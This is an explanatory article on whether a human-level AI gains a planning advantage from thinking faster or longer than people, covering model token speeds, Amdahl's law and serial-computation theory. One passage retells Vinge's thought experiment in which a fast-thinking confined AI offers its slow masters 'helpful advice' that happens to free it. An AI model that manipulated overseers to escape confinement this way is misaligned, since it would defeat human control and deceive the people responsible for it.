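# Does extra thinking time let a human-level AI plan better than people?

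## What is the claim that an AI could out-think people simply by having more time?

The claim is that a human-level AI could plan better than people by doing more thinking before a decision is due. A human-level AI is one whose thinking is, step for step, about as good as a capable person's. If it also thinks faster than a person, works through the night and stays on one problem without interruption, it will have done far more thinking by any given deadline than a person could. Its plan should then be better, because it has had time to consider more options and find the mistakes in its first ideas.

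Extra time to think can help people without making them any cleverer. Most chess players, for example, would rather have two hours on the clock than five minutes. It is much less obvious that this advantage carries over to a business or a war, where other people act in the meantime and many of the facts are unknown.

### Where the extra time would come from

Writers on the subject usually begin with speed. A system's speed-up is how many times faster than a person it does the same thinking, so at a speed-up of ten it does ten hours of human thought in one hour. An AI could also work longer hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes up about 40, so a machine that never stops has a little over four times the working hours, even if it thinks at a human pace. It could avoid interruptions too. A person working on a hard problem also has meetings, messages and other duties, and loses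 more time remembering where they left off.

The three gains multiply, but they differ greatly in size. A week has only 168 hours, so working round the clock gives a factor of about four. Freedom from interruption might double that, compared with someone who loses half their working week to other things. People can close part of both gaps by working in shifts or clearing a colleague's diary. An advantage in the thousands would have to rest on faster steps. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to a recent book on AI risk, claims that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, or more, and that never sleep or eat.

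Having more time to think is different from thinking better or having many copies of the same mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made similar distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". The claim about time is slightly broader than speed superintelligence, because a machine that thought at human speed but never slept would also have extra time.

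### One after another, or side by side

Extra copies of an AI can't always substitute for a faster one, because some work can't be divided. Ten friends can address two hundred envelopes in about a tenth of the time one would take, since nobody has to see anybody else's envelope. But in a treasure hunt where each clue gives the hiding place of the next, ten friends finish hardly sooner than one, because nobody can look for the fifth clue until somebody has read the fourth. A runner who is twice as fast would finish the hunt in about half the time.

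Addressing envelopes suits parallel computation, in which many computations run at once and none waits for another's result. The treasure hunt needs serial time, which is time for steps that each use the result of the one before. Planning involves both. Someone can list a company's possible responses to a competitor's price cut in any order, but they must choose a response before working out what the competitor would do next.

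*Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, compares speed with numbers. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. A group also has to spend effort on communication, and adding people doesn't make any member faster. The guide infers that a single fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at any task. It notes a possible exception, that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but plays this down because one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. That reply works for approaches but is weaker for knowledge, which a single mind would first have to acquire.

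Calling an AI "faster" can hide the difference between serial and parallel work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on machine intelligence beyond the human level, says that more computing power can speed up an AI's internal processing through depth, meaning quicker sequential computation, or breadth, meaning more computation in parallel. Only depth gives the AI more serial thinking time. The paper lists copying as a separate advantage, because a copy can carry over an AI's memory state as well as its program.

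Thinking time also differs from wall-clock time, which is time as it passes in the world. A mind with a speed-up of ten can do half an hour's thinking in the three minutes a kettle takes to boil, but the speed-up doesn't make the kettle boil faster.

Both distinctions apply to language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being about three quarters of an English word. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed series of calculations, then adds the token to the text and begins again. Because the series has a fixed length, the model can do only a limited number of steps that build on one another before each token. It gets further by writing down intermediate results that it can use in later rounds, much as a person does long division on paper. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.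 The computation it takes is part of test-time compute, which is computation spent on a problem when the model is in use rather than during training. A longer chain gives the model more serial time. Running a hundred chains side by side and keeping the best answer also uses more test-time compute, but no chain can build on another's partial results.

### Vinge's prisoner and Bostrom's teacup

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described a mind that is fast without being clever. Vinge (1993) was arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he thought, such prisoners would surely come up with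 "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters, so a scheme that takes the prisoner five years is ready in under three minutes of the masters' time. But if a master takes one minute to reply to a message, the prisoner waits nearly two years for the answer. Vinge's prisoner therefore has a great deal of time to think but very few chances to find out how the masters react.

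Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and did not regard it as the important case. Strong superhumanity would involve more than a higher clock speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Elsewhere in the paper, he suggests why speed might matter to a mind that can already plan. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out "what if" questions in their heads. A machine that ran such simulations much faster would extend this advantage. The size of the gain depends on how well the simulations match the world.

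In October 1997, Bostrom asked on an internet mailing list whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if someone sped it up enough. Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, recalled an earlier debate in which he had argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long or hard they thought. He had proposed testing this by giving an average person unlimited time to solve hard problems from Mensa, the high-IQ society. Anders Sandberg (1997), replying under the same title, distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given period. He thought that speeding up a mind raises only the quantitative kind. An *FAQ* on superintelligence from the Extropians mailing list similarly classed a human-like brain running at a thousand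 times normal speed as "weak superintelligence", able to think a thousand times more thoughts in a given time.

These objections weaken the claim about planning less than they may seem to. Finney chose two of the hardest discoveries in physics, which nearly all capable people would have missed. Planning a hospital's move to a new building requires little that a capable person could not work out with enough time. Sandberg's division is harder to answer. If it held strictly, a fast mind would produce ten ordinary plans in the time a person took to produce one, and none of the ten would be any better. But the fast mind could still choose the best of the ten, if it could recognise it. Much of the dispute about extra time is about whether a mind can reach better plans this way, by producing many ideas, checking them and discarding the weaker ones.

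Bostrom's later treatment in *Superintelligence* is the best known. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the central passage, which concerns a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a human brain). At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. In Bostrom's example, a friend drops a teacup, and the mind running at ten thousand times human speed sees it fall towards the carpet over several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

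"Several hours" is an overestimate. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, or an hour and a quarter at that speed-up. The wait for the replacement cup matters more. The emulation can order it before the old cup lands, but if it arrives two days later, the emulation has waited the equivalent of 55 years.

### The hundred-step brain

A separate argument came from biology. Neurons take milliseconds to respond, while a person needs perhaps a second or less to recognise a face or understand a sentence. Only about a hundred sequential neural steps fit into that time, so the brain must do most of the work in parallel. In *Computational Constraints from Biology*, Feldman (1984) counted this "remarkably small number" of steps among the most obvious constraints on any theory of how the mind works. He was writing about human cognition and made no claim about machines there.

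*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an electronic book about AI, uses the same observation differently, listing speed and serial depth as separate advantages of machines. It says a machine can pass signals about four million times faster than the brain's nerve fibres, which carry them at 75 metres per second or less. On serial depth, it says the brain cannot rapidly perform any computation of more than a hundred sequential steps, while a machine can combine long sequences with parallel work.

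The word "rapidly" restricts the limit to what a person does in about a second. Someone who reasons for an hour, often with pen and paper, can combine thousands of these short steps to follow a very long argument, though slow neurons limit how soon they finish. The factor of four million compares signals in wires with signals in nerves. It doesn't measure how much faster a machine would think, because a machine may need far more elementary steps than a brain to produce one useful thought.

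### A yardstick in human hours

None of these arguments includes a way to check whether a given AI has the advantage. *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), provides part of one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Ngo defines it on a scale of time, whereas many writers treat it as a threshold that a system either has or has not crossed. In his terms, a t-AGI is a system that does better than most experts at the majority of cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. His examples of t range from one second to one year.

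| Time the experts have | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Trivia questions, recognising objects, basic physical intuition |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text, looking up facts, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, diagnosing patients |
| 1 day | Insightful essays, negotiating business deals, developing new apps |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects, new scientific discoveries |
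| 1 year | Basically everything |

The limit t applies to the experts, not the AI. Ngo leaves aside how long the AI runs and how many copies work on the task, because he expects the main obstacle to be doing the task at all. Testing the claim about time requires measuring how long the AI runs as well. Suppose an AI takes one hour to make a plan, and experts need forty hours to produce one as good. With a one-hour deadline, the AI can then match forty hours of expert work. This comparison alone cannot show whether speed or cleverness made the difference. To find out, someone would also have to vary the AI's thinking time and see whether the plan changed.

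Ngo expects the first system that matches experts given time 100t to be far better than any human at tasks that take only time t. He extends the notation to groups with (t,n)-AGI, a system that beats any n people working together for time t. He thinks of superintelligence as the case where t is one year and n is eight billion.

One reader of the post objected that its time measure leaves out earlier learning. A chess grandmaster who looks at a position for one second draws on years of study. The reader had himself spent a month or two studying a new type of lidar, a laser instrument for measuring distance, and could then immediately answer questions that he thought a language model could not. Ngo replied that the comparison should be on the month of research, and that quizzing the expert on the results afterwards is unfair to the AI. The reader's other point is harder to dismiss. He said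 that a month spent building new concepts may be far harder for an AI than a month spent summarising an enormous book. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at the same time, which means that a single value of t averages over very uneven abilities.

### What the claim needs

Extra time can give a human-level AI better plans than people only if more thinking improves its plans. Even a competent thinker may not benefit from more time. The same reader of Ngo's post guessed that if GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could not answer a question about string theory in five minutes, it probably could not do so in a thousand years. A system may go round in circles, lose track of what it has established, or lack a fact that it cannot work out by thinking.

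The plan must also still fit the world when it is used. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, gives the example of a weather forecast that once would have taken years to calculate and becomes useful only when a computer can finish it in hours, before the weather it predicts arrives. But Sandberg also points out that a decision can be made only once enough information has arrived, and that very fast decisions may be worse because they rest on little data.

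The same difficulty applies to Ngo's prediction that by the end of 2025 AI systems would be better than any individual human, across many domains, at writing down effective plans for the real world. Readers disputed the prediction, and Ngo added that writing down plans is of limited use, since the best ones are often of the form "try X, see what happens, iterate". A faster planner can choose X sooner, but it still has to wait for the results.

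## How much more thinking time can an AI have, and how much calendar time does it save?

In late 2026, a leading language model writes about 50 tokens a second at standard speed, which is nearly 40 words. Some models write more than ten times as fast on special hardware. Nobody speaks or types that fast, but a model may need many more words than a person to reach the same conclusion, so its speed-up over people may be smaller than the difference in writing speed. Most projects also involve waiting that faster thinking cannot shorten.

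### How fast models write

The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists speeds of 45 to 49, apparently in tokens a second, on its page *GPT-6 Astra*, which covers the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The firm has also published a figure of 54 for the same model, and its Korean edition gives 71. At standard speed, a million tokens of output cost $50.

Customers can pay for more speed. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a "fast mode" that ran Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times its usual speed. Simon Willison's *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”* gives the price as $150 per million output tokens, six times the usual $25. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, gives the standard speed as 68.2 tokens a second, so fast mode would have reached about 170.

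Anthropic has since cut the price. Its developer guide, *Fast mode*, lists $40 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026, again at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. The company says that fast mode runs the same model with no loss of ability. Output is faster once it begins, but customers should not expect the first token any sooner. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long tasks that a model carries out alone, because speed matters less there. That advice suits someone who wants a report by morning, but speed would matter more to someone trying to out-think a rival.

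OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also offers faster output, at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, and guarantees large customers more than 80 tokens a second. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to AI models, measured GPT-6 Astra in fast mode at 84 tokens a second. This mode costs $100 per million output tokens, double the standard price, and is 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast, depending on which measurement of standard speed is used. A model writing at 84 tokens a second for a week would produce about 51 million tokens, which would cost about $5,000 plus charges for the text it reads.

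Much higher speeds have come from different chips. In August 2026, OpenAI offered a few customers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard speed, on hardware from the chip company Cerebras (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). OpenAI gave no price. Six months earlier, it had run a smaller model at more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*, 2026). Willison, who asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, found the small model much faster than the full-sized one but thought the full-sized model's pelican was "a lot better".

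Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, a Czech news report of December 2026, cites Amazon's figures showing that a programming model called Ergo generates up to 2,200 tokens a second on the company's new chip, compared with just over 400 on its ordinary AI chip. The highest speed, which Willison reports as 17,000 tokens a second, comes from a chip that the Canadian start-up Taalas built around a single small model from July 2024, Llama 3.1 8B. The chip stores each of the model's parameters in only three or six bits, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

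Most of these top speeds are the sellers' own claims. Even so, buyers in late 2026 can get about 2.5 times the standard speed from a leading model without losing quality, and a few selected buyers can get 14 times. Anyone who wants more speed has to use a smaller or more specialised model.

### What limits the speed

Writers who expect far higher speeds often compare brain cells with computer chips. Synapses, the connections between neurons, typically fire between one and a hundred times a second, while the clock in a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second. The researcher Ege Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that this comparison is misleading because a chip doesn't complete a useful piece of thinking in one tick.

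His argument starts with the chip and works up to the token. A language model's work is mostly matrix multiplication, which combines large grids of numbers. The chip has to fetch these numbers before it can multiply them. An Nvidia A100 chip takes about 30 clock cycles to fetch them from the nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. With other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second). One large enough to use the whole chip takes about 100.

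A large model has around 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two matrix multiplications in sequence. Every multiplication uses the result of the one before, so about 200 of them must follow one another for each token:

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

The chip can work on many customers' requests during those 20 milliseconds, which raises its total output but doesn't speed up any single chain of thought.

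Erdil's result is close to the standard speed of leading models in 2026, but some services are faster, so it is not a general limit. One reason is that the 100-microsecond figure applies when the owner wants to use the chip efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. To get near that speed with a large model, engineers have to divide every layer among many chips, which then lose time exchanging results. Each chip also produces less in total, which may partly explain why faster service costs more.

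Newer hardware also reduces the time spent reading from memory. Computertrends explains that a chip must load all of a model's parameters for every token, so speed depends mainly on how fast data can move. Amazon's new chip stores the parameters in memory on the chip itself, while a separate chip reads the user's request. Cerebras makes a chip with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory that is 57 times the size of an H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100. Such hardware can leave a lot of room for improvement. Willison's notes report that Cerebras ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at 450 tokens a second in August 2024 and at about 2,000 two months later.

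Some models produce tokens in batches instead of one at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a passage of blank tokens and fills in a batch each round, so it may finish in about ten rounds. Willison recorded 857 tokens a second from an experimental Google model of this kind in May 2025. Such a model gets less serial thinking time than its token count suggests, because the tokens in one batch cannot build on one another.

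The essayist Gwern thinks engineers could make AI much faster still. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a Cerebras system that completed a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds and lists ten ways to shorten the wait. For example, developers could design a programming language that needs fewer tokens, train the model to reason more tersely, or remove some of its layers. They could run several short chains of thought in parallel and keep the best. They could also build a chip with one model's parameters permanently wired in and cool it enough to run at a higher clock speed. Gwern would not be surprised if all these changes together cut the time for the task to about 10 milliseconds.

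That would be a further 150-fold gain, but it is a guess, and the ten savings may not multiply. For example, if developers cut the chain of thought to a few tokens, generating each token faster saves less time. Several of the changes would also make the model less capable. Gwern's argument is stronger as a case against a natural limit near human speed than as a forecast. Taalas has since built something close to the chip with a model wired in, though the model is far smaller than the leading ones.

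In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips suggested a much larger number. The engineer calculated that a chip with a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in a model with 175 billion parameters could run about a million times faster than a brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. Another reader pointed out that the layers would still have to run in sequence and that signals take time to cross so much hardware. A single chip with a million billion such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and the speed of light alone would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer answered that designers would spread the work over thousands of smaller chips, but expected nobody to build the machine, because slower hardware that many users share earns more money.

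### Why a faster token is not always a faster thought

A model can produce tokens at a steady rate and still take much longer over one task than another. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra on the same tests at each of its five effort levels, which control how much the model reasons. Its speed in tokens per second hardly changed, but the time it took per task did.

| Effort level | Score | Output tokens, all tests (millions) | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer begins |
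|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 200 |

The model wrote about five times as many tokens at maximum effort as at low effort, and took about six times as long. If a hard plan needs ten times as many tokens as an easy one, a model that writes ten times faster will take as long on the hard plan as the slower model takes on the easy one.

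OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that these newer models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If so, they can finish a plan in less time, even if each token takes as long as before.

A speed-up can only be stated for a given task at a given quality. In Erdil's discussion, one participant estimated that a language model writes text about 20 times as fast as a quick typist, while a computer multiplies large whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast as a person. According to the same discussion, a chess program on an ordinary computer in 1997 could match the best human players only if it had far more time than they did, even though it may have examined many more positions per second than a grandmaster.

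### How fast people think

Calculating a speed-up also requires an estimate of how fast people think, and no available figure measures this directly. People speak about 150 words a minute in conversation, or a little over three tokens a second. A quick typist types about one word a second. Erdil describes 50 tokens a second as not too far from human reading speed, but that is 2,250 words a minute, and most adults read a few hundred.

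A comparison based on information theory gives a lower number. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay on AI assistants and robots, repeats an estimate that people consciously perceive only about ten bits a second, out of about a billion that their senses take in. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits are enough to pick one item out of 1,024. The essay compares this rate to one token a second from a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. By that measure, a model writing 50 tokens a second is about 50 times as fast as a person.

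But the ten bits leave out nearly all the work that produces them. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then chooses one of 32 legal moves has produced five bits, and counting only those bits would greatly understate how much the player thought. Measuring thought by speech has the same problem, because people can think without putting every step into words, even silently.

Erdil compares computing power instead and gets the opposite result. He uses a common estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second, similar to one H100. When he wrote, a language model needed between 10^11 and 10^12 calculations per token. The brain would therefore have enough capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and Erdil concludes that these models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. This comparison also has a weakness, because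 much of the brain's capacity goes to seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, and a person can't switch all of it to a task such as planning a budget.

Depending on the method, one second of a person's thinking converts to between one and 10,000 tokens. Timing a person and a model on the same task would avoid this conversion, as long as their results were equally good.

A model can also write quickly but react slowly. *Ultra Instinct* puts the wait before a typical chatbot's first token at about half a second, so the chatbot can respond once or twice a second. People adjust to one another five to ten times a second in conversation, and decide where to look or put their hands about ten times a second. Such delays matter little for a plan due next month, but they can cause problems when the situation changes while the model is working.

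### Adding the hours

The factor of about four for an AI that works round the clock is probably too low, because few people can do demanding mental work for all 40 hours of a full-time week. For a person who manages six hours a day, five days a week, the factor is 168 / 30 = 5.6.

This factor depends on the deadline. If a decision is due in an hour, both the person and the AI can work for the whole hour, and the AI gains nothing from not sleeping. If it is due in 24 hours, the person might work for six of them, which gives a factor of four. The full 5.6 applies only over a week or more, and only if the AI can work coherently on one problem for that long. It also assumes that the person makes no progress on the problem outside working hours, although many people have had useful ideas then.

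Multiplying the hours by the speed-up gives the total advantage in thinking time. The results below combine the 5.6 figure with three sets of assumptions. "Human pace" means the rate at which a person would produce text if they wrote down all their thinking.

| Model's speed | Human pace | Tokens the model needs, compared with a person | Speed-up | Total over a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 150 words a minute | Ten times as many | 1.5 | 8 |
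| 50 tokens/s | 60 words a minute | The same number | 38 | 210 |
| 750 tokens/s | 60 words a minute | The same number | 560 | 3,150 |

The highest total is about 375 times the lowest. Faster hardware accounts for a factor of only 15, and the other factor of 25 comes from guesses about how fast people think and how many tokens a model needs to do the same thinking. With Erdil's estimate of the brain's capacity, the AI's advantage could disappear. If a person's thinking is equivalent to 1,000 tokens a second, a model running nonstop at 50 tokens a second does only 0.28 times as much thinking in a week as the person does.

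The claim that AI already thinks thousands of times faster than people therefore depends on the most favourable assumption at every step. A speedup in the hundreds is easier to justify, but it still assumes that a model's token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought.

### How much sooner a project finishes

Even a very large advantage in thinking time may save little calendar time. Suppose a project takes 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for test results. If an AI thinks 100 times faster, the thinking takes half a day, but the tests still take 50 days. The project then finishes in 50.5 days instead of 100, about twice as fast.

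Computer engineers use the same calculation, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run when they speed up only part of it. Let p be the share of the project's time that goes on thinking and s the speed-up for that share. If the original project takes one unit of time, the thinking now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project becomes faster by a factor of

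S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Speed-up of thinking (s) | Half the project is thinking (p = 0.5) | 90% is thinking (p = 0.9) | 99% is thinking (p = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |

S cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s becomes. In the 100-day example, raising the speed-up from 100 to 1,000 saves another 11 hours. The disagreement over whether AI thinks 200 or 3,000 times faster than people hardly matters for a project like this one, but it would matter for a mathematician working on a proof, who spends almost all the time thinking.

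Many ordinary plans have a small p. A hospital team might spend four weeks designing a drug trial, three weeks waiting for an ethics committee, twelve weeks treating patients and one week analysing the results. Only five of those 20 weeks are thinking, so the project would still take a little over 15 weeks if the thinking were 100 times faster. The chip engineer in Erdil's discussion, who believed that a machine could run a million times faster than a brain, also conceded that robots could not move that fast, that cameras could not gather enough light for each new picture, and that physical limits would hold back research at speed-ups far below a million.

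Some of the waiting is time that others spend thinking. The ethics committee's three weeks include reading and discussing the application, which would take less time if the committee had a fast AI to help. Waits for computer runs can also include thinking time. OpenAI says that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast mode is beginning to let them fit several rounds into a working day. That is possible only if the model spent part of the overnight wait writing. OpenAI has a product to sell and gives no measurements, but the example shows that p can rise when more of the participants become faster.

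Amazon reports a larger saving from its chip design. According to Computertrends, teams of AI agents ran hundreds of experiments at the same time, with automatic checks on whether each design worked. In about a week they finished a job that had taken engineers months, and the resulting circuit was almost 30 per cent more energy-efficient. If "months" means three, the work went about 13 times faster. The agents could test their designs in software instead of waiting for a factory to make each one. Much of the saving may also have come from running experiments side by side, which requires many agents but not fast ones.

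### Can thinking replace waiting?

Amdahl's law treats the waiting as fixed, but a fast thinker could reduce it by choosing better experiments. A team that plans to test 40 battery materials, each for a month, could perhaps rule out half of them in advance by studying the chemistry more carefully. People do this too, but they have to stop when further study would take longer than running the test. An AI with a large speed-up can do much more study before reaching that point.

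Suppose that in the 100-day project, ten times as much thinking would make half the tests unnecessary. People would need 500 days of thinking instead of 50, so they would do better to run all the tests. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast could do the 500 days of thinking in five days. With 25 days of testing, it would finish in 30 days instead of 50.5. If it did the original amount of thinking, but ten times faster still, it would save only about 11 hours.

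A fast thinker can also use the time while it waits. Gwern suggests that a model waiting for a user's answer could work out a response to each of the most likely answers, and then to whatever might follow, so that a response is ready when the real answer arrives. But the number of cases grows quickly. With three possible answers at each of five rounds, there are 243 sequences to prepare for, and all the work is wasted if the user gives an answer outside those three.

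Thinking can replace experiments to the extent that existing knowledge predicts their results. An engineer can often calculate whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it. A chemist has more trouble calculating whether a new drug will harm the liver, and if current theory leaves out the mechanism, a thousand years of reasoning from that theory may not reveal it. The AI can still choose the most informative test and design it well, but it has to run the test. To learn whether patients are still better after twelve weeks of treatment, the hospital team has to wait the full twelve weeks, however well the AI designs the experiment.

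## When must thinking be done one step after another?

When each step needs the result of the one before, one fast thinker can finish sooner than any number of slower ones. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 hours of thinking at human speed, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 100 of those hours. A thousand people would need at least 100 hours, however well they shared the work. One mind working 20 times faster than a person would finish in 50 hours, even though the thousand people together can do 50 times as much thinking per hour.

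If the longest chain took only one hour, the thousand people could finish first, in two hours or less, while the fast mind would still need 50. So the value of serial time depends on which steps of a problem must wait for others.

### Easy and hard Sudoku

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, so several people could take a few each. In a hard one, the blanks depend on each other, and the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may need as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. The hypothesis is that many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting how systems change, resemble the hard puzzle, so more parallel computation alone would not solve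 them.

Formally, the question is how the number of sequential steps grows with the size of the problem. One person adding up 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions, one after another. With 512 people, each can add one pair, then half of them can add the results in pairs, and so on, which gives the total in ten rounds. Doubling both the list and the number of people adds only one round, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

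Computer scientists call the class of problems that allow this kind of saving TC, for threshold circuits. A yes-or-no problem with an input of size N is in TC if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with polynomial width and polylogarithmic depth. Width is the number of gates that work side by side, and "polynomial" means it grows no faster than some fixed power of N, such as N³. Depth is the number of layers that must work in sequence, and "polylogarithmic" means it grows no faster than some fixed power of log N. For an input of 1,024 items, log₂ N is 10 and (log₂ N)² is 100.

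Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside the complexity class TC. Their definition covers only yes-or-no problems, but this is a minor restriction because choosing among 1,024 options amounts to answering ten yes-or-no questions.

The definition matters in practice only if an ordinary computer can solve some problems outside TC in a manageable number of steps, meaning one that is polynomial in N. The problems that can be solved this way make up the class P, which contains all of TC. Most theorists believe that P also contains problems outside TC, but nobody has proved it, and Liu and colleagues state it as an assumption.

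Much of the evidence comes from problems such as working out the output of a large network of logic gates. Each gate is easy to evaluate once its inputs are known, but those inputs may depend on other gates. This problem is P-complete, meaning that a computer can efficiently translate any problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for it would therefore give a fast parallel method for everything in P, and researchers have not found one despite decades of work.

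Very simple systems can be just as hard to shortcut. In Rule 110, eight fixed rules determine each new row of cells from the row above. No known general method finds the value of a cell in row one million without working through the rows before it. Predicting how balls will collide is equally serial in general, because billiard balls can in principle be arranged to carry out any computation. Liu and colleagues also list mathematical questions and sequential decisions with these examples, but they offer the whole list as a hypothesis.

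### Why some decisions resist parallel thinking

The paper also proves a theorem about decisions, using a game built for the proof. The player sees two networks of logic gates, one complicated and the other a plain chain of known length. The player picks a gate in one network, and the other network disappears. After that, the player may add one gate per turn. The score is the depth of the deepest chosen gate if every chosen gate outputs 1, and zero otherwise.

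The right first move depends on how far the 1s reach into the complicated network. If they reach layer 500 and the chain has only 20 gates, the player should choose the complicated network. But a 1988 result shows that estimating this depth even to within a constant factor is P-complete.

Suppose a parallel method always made nearly the best first move. Someone could run it on many versions of the game at once, each offering a choice between the same complicated network and a chain of 1, 2, 4, 8 or more gates. The chain length at which its choice switched would give a rough estimate of the network's depth. But no parallel method can make that estimate if TC is smaller than P. In that case, for any fraction of the best possible score, even 1%, every parallel method gets less than that in some version of the game.

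Real-life planning can be hard for the same reason as this artificial game. Whether a first move is good can depend on consequences many steps later, which nobody can see without working through the steps in between.

Liu and colleagues point out several ways around the theorem. A player can simulate the game step by step before choosing. In some applications, a rare disaster may be acceptable. A long serial computation can also find a good rule in advance, which the player then applies quickly, as a chess grandmaster does. Some of the serial thinking behind a decision can therefore happen before the question is asked, and people who have prepared for years have already done some of it.

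### How written reasoning adds steps

A transformer, the design behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers. In one pass through them it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the part of TC where depth does not grow with the input. This rules out some problems that a team of people could share quite easily. Suppose someone rearranges five cups many times and asks where each cup ends up. A team could combine the list of rearrangements in pairs, as with the 1,024 numbers, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list. A network of fixed depth would, in effect, have to memorise the answer for every possible list. Five cups can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are about 6 × 10²⁰ lists of just ten rearrangements.

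A chain of thought removes this limit, because each new token adds another pass through the layers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model with 96 layers performs 96 sequential steps in one pass and 3,145,728 when it writes 32,768 tokens. With a chain whose length is polynomial in the input size, a transformer can in theory solve every problem in P.

The number of reasoning steps has to vary with the problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning as a search in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the reasoner has found so far. A model that always writes exactly five steps can't choose when to stop. The paper also cites an idealised result that a transformer allowed t written steps can simulate any computation of t steps. Such theorems describe what a suitable transformer could compute, but they don't guarantee that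 training will produce one that uses its extra steps well.

Not every repeated process adds serial depth. Diffusion language models work in rounds, but Liu and colleagues prove that a model whose underlying network has fixed depth stays in TC⁰ however many rounds it runs, provided that it is well trained and the space of possible solutions does not grow too quickly.

Written reasoning can also take more sequential steps than the problem requires. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares it with "latent thought", in which a model feeds its internal state back into itself without writing words. The paper shows that a chain of thought can carry out a computation in steps proportional to the total number of operations, whereas latent thought needs rounds proportional only to the length of the longest chain of dependent operations. For the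 1,024 numbers, that means about a thousand written steps or about ten rounds of latent thought.

Working in parallel saves steps, but the model must be large enough to handle all the work at once. Written reasoning has the advantage that its tokens are chosen partly at random, which lets it estimate how many solutions a problem has when exact counting is not feasible. Still, Xu and Sato's result means that a long chain of thought doesn't prove that a problem needed that many steps. A different design could finish some plans sooner on the same chips.

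### What the theory leaves open

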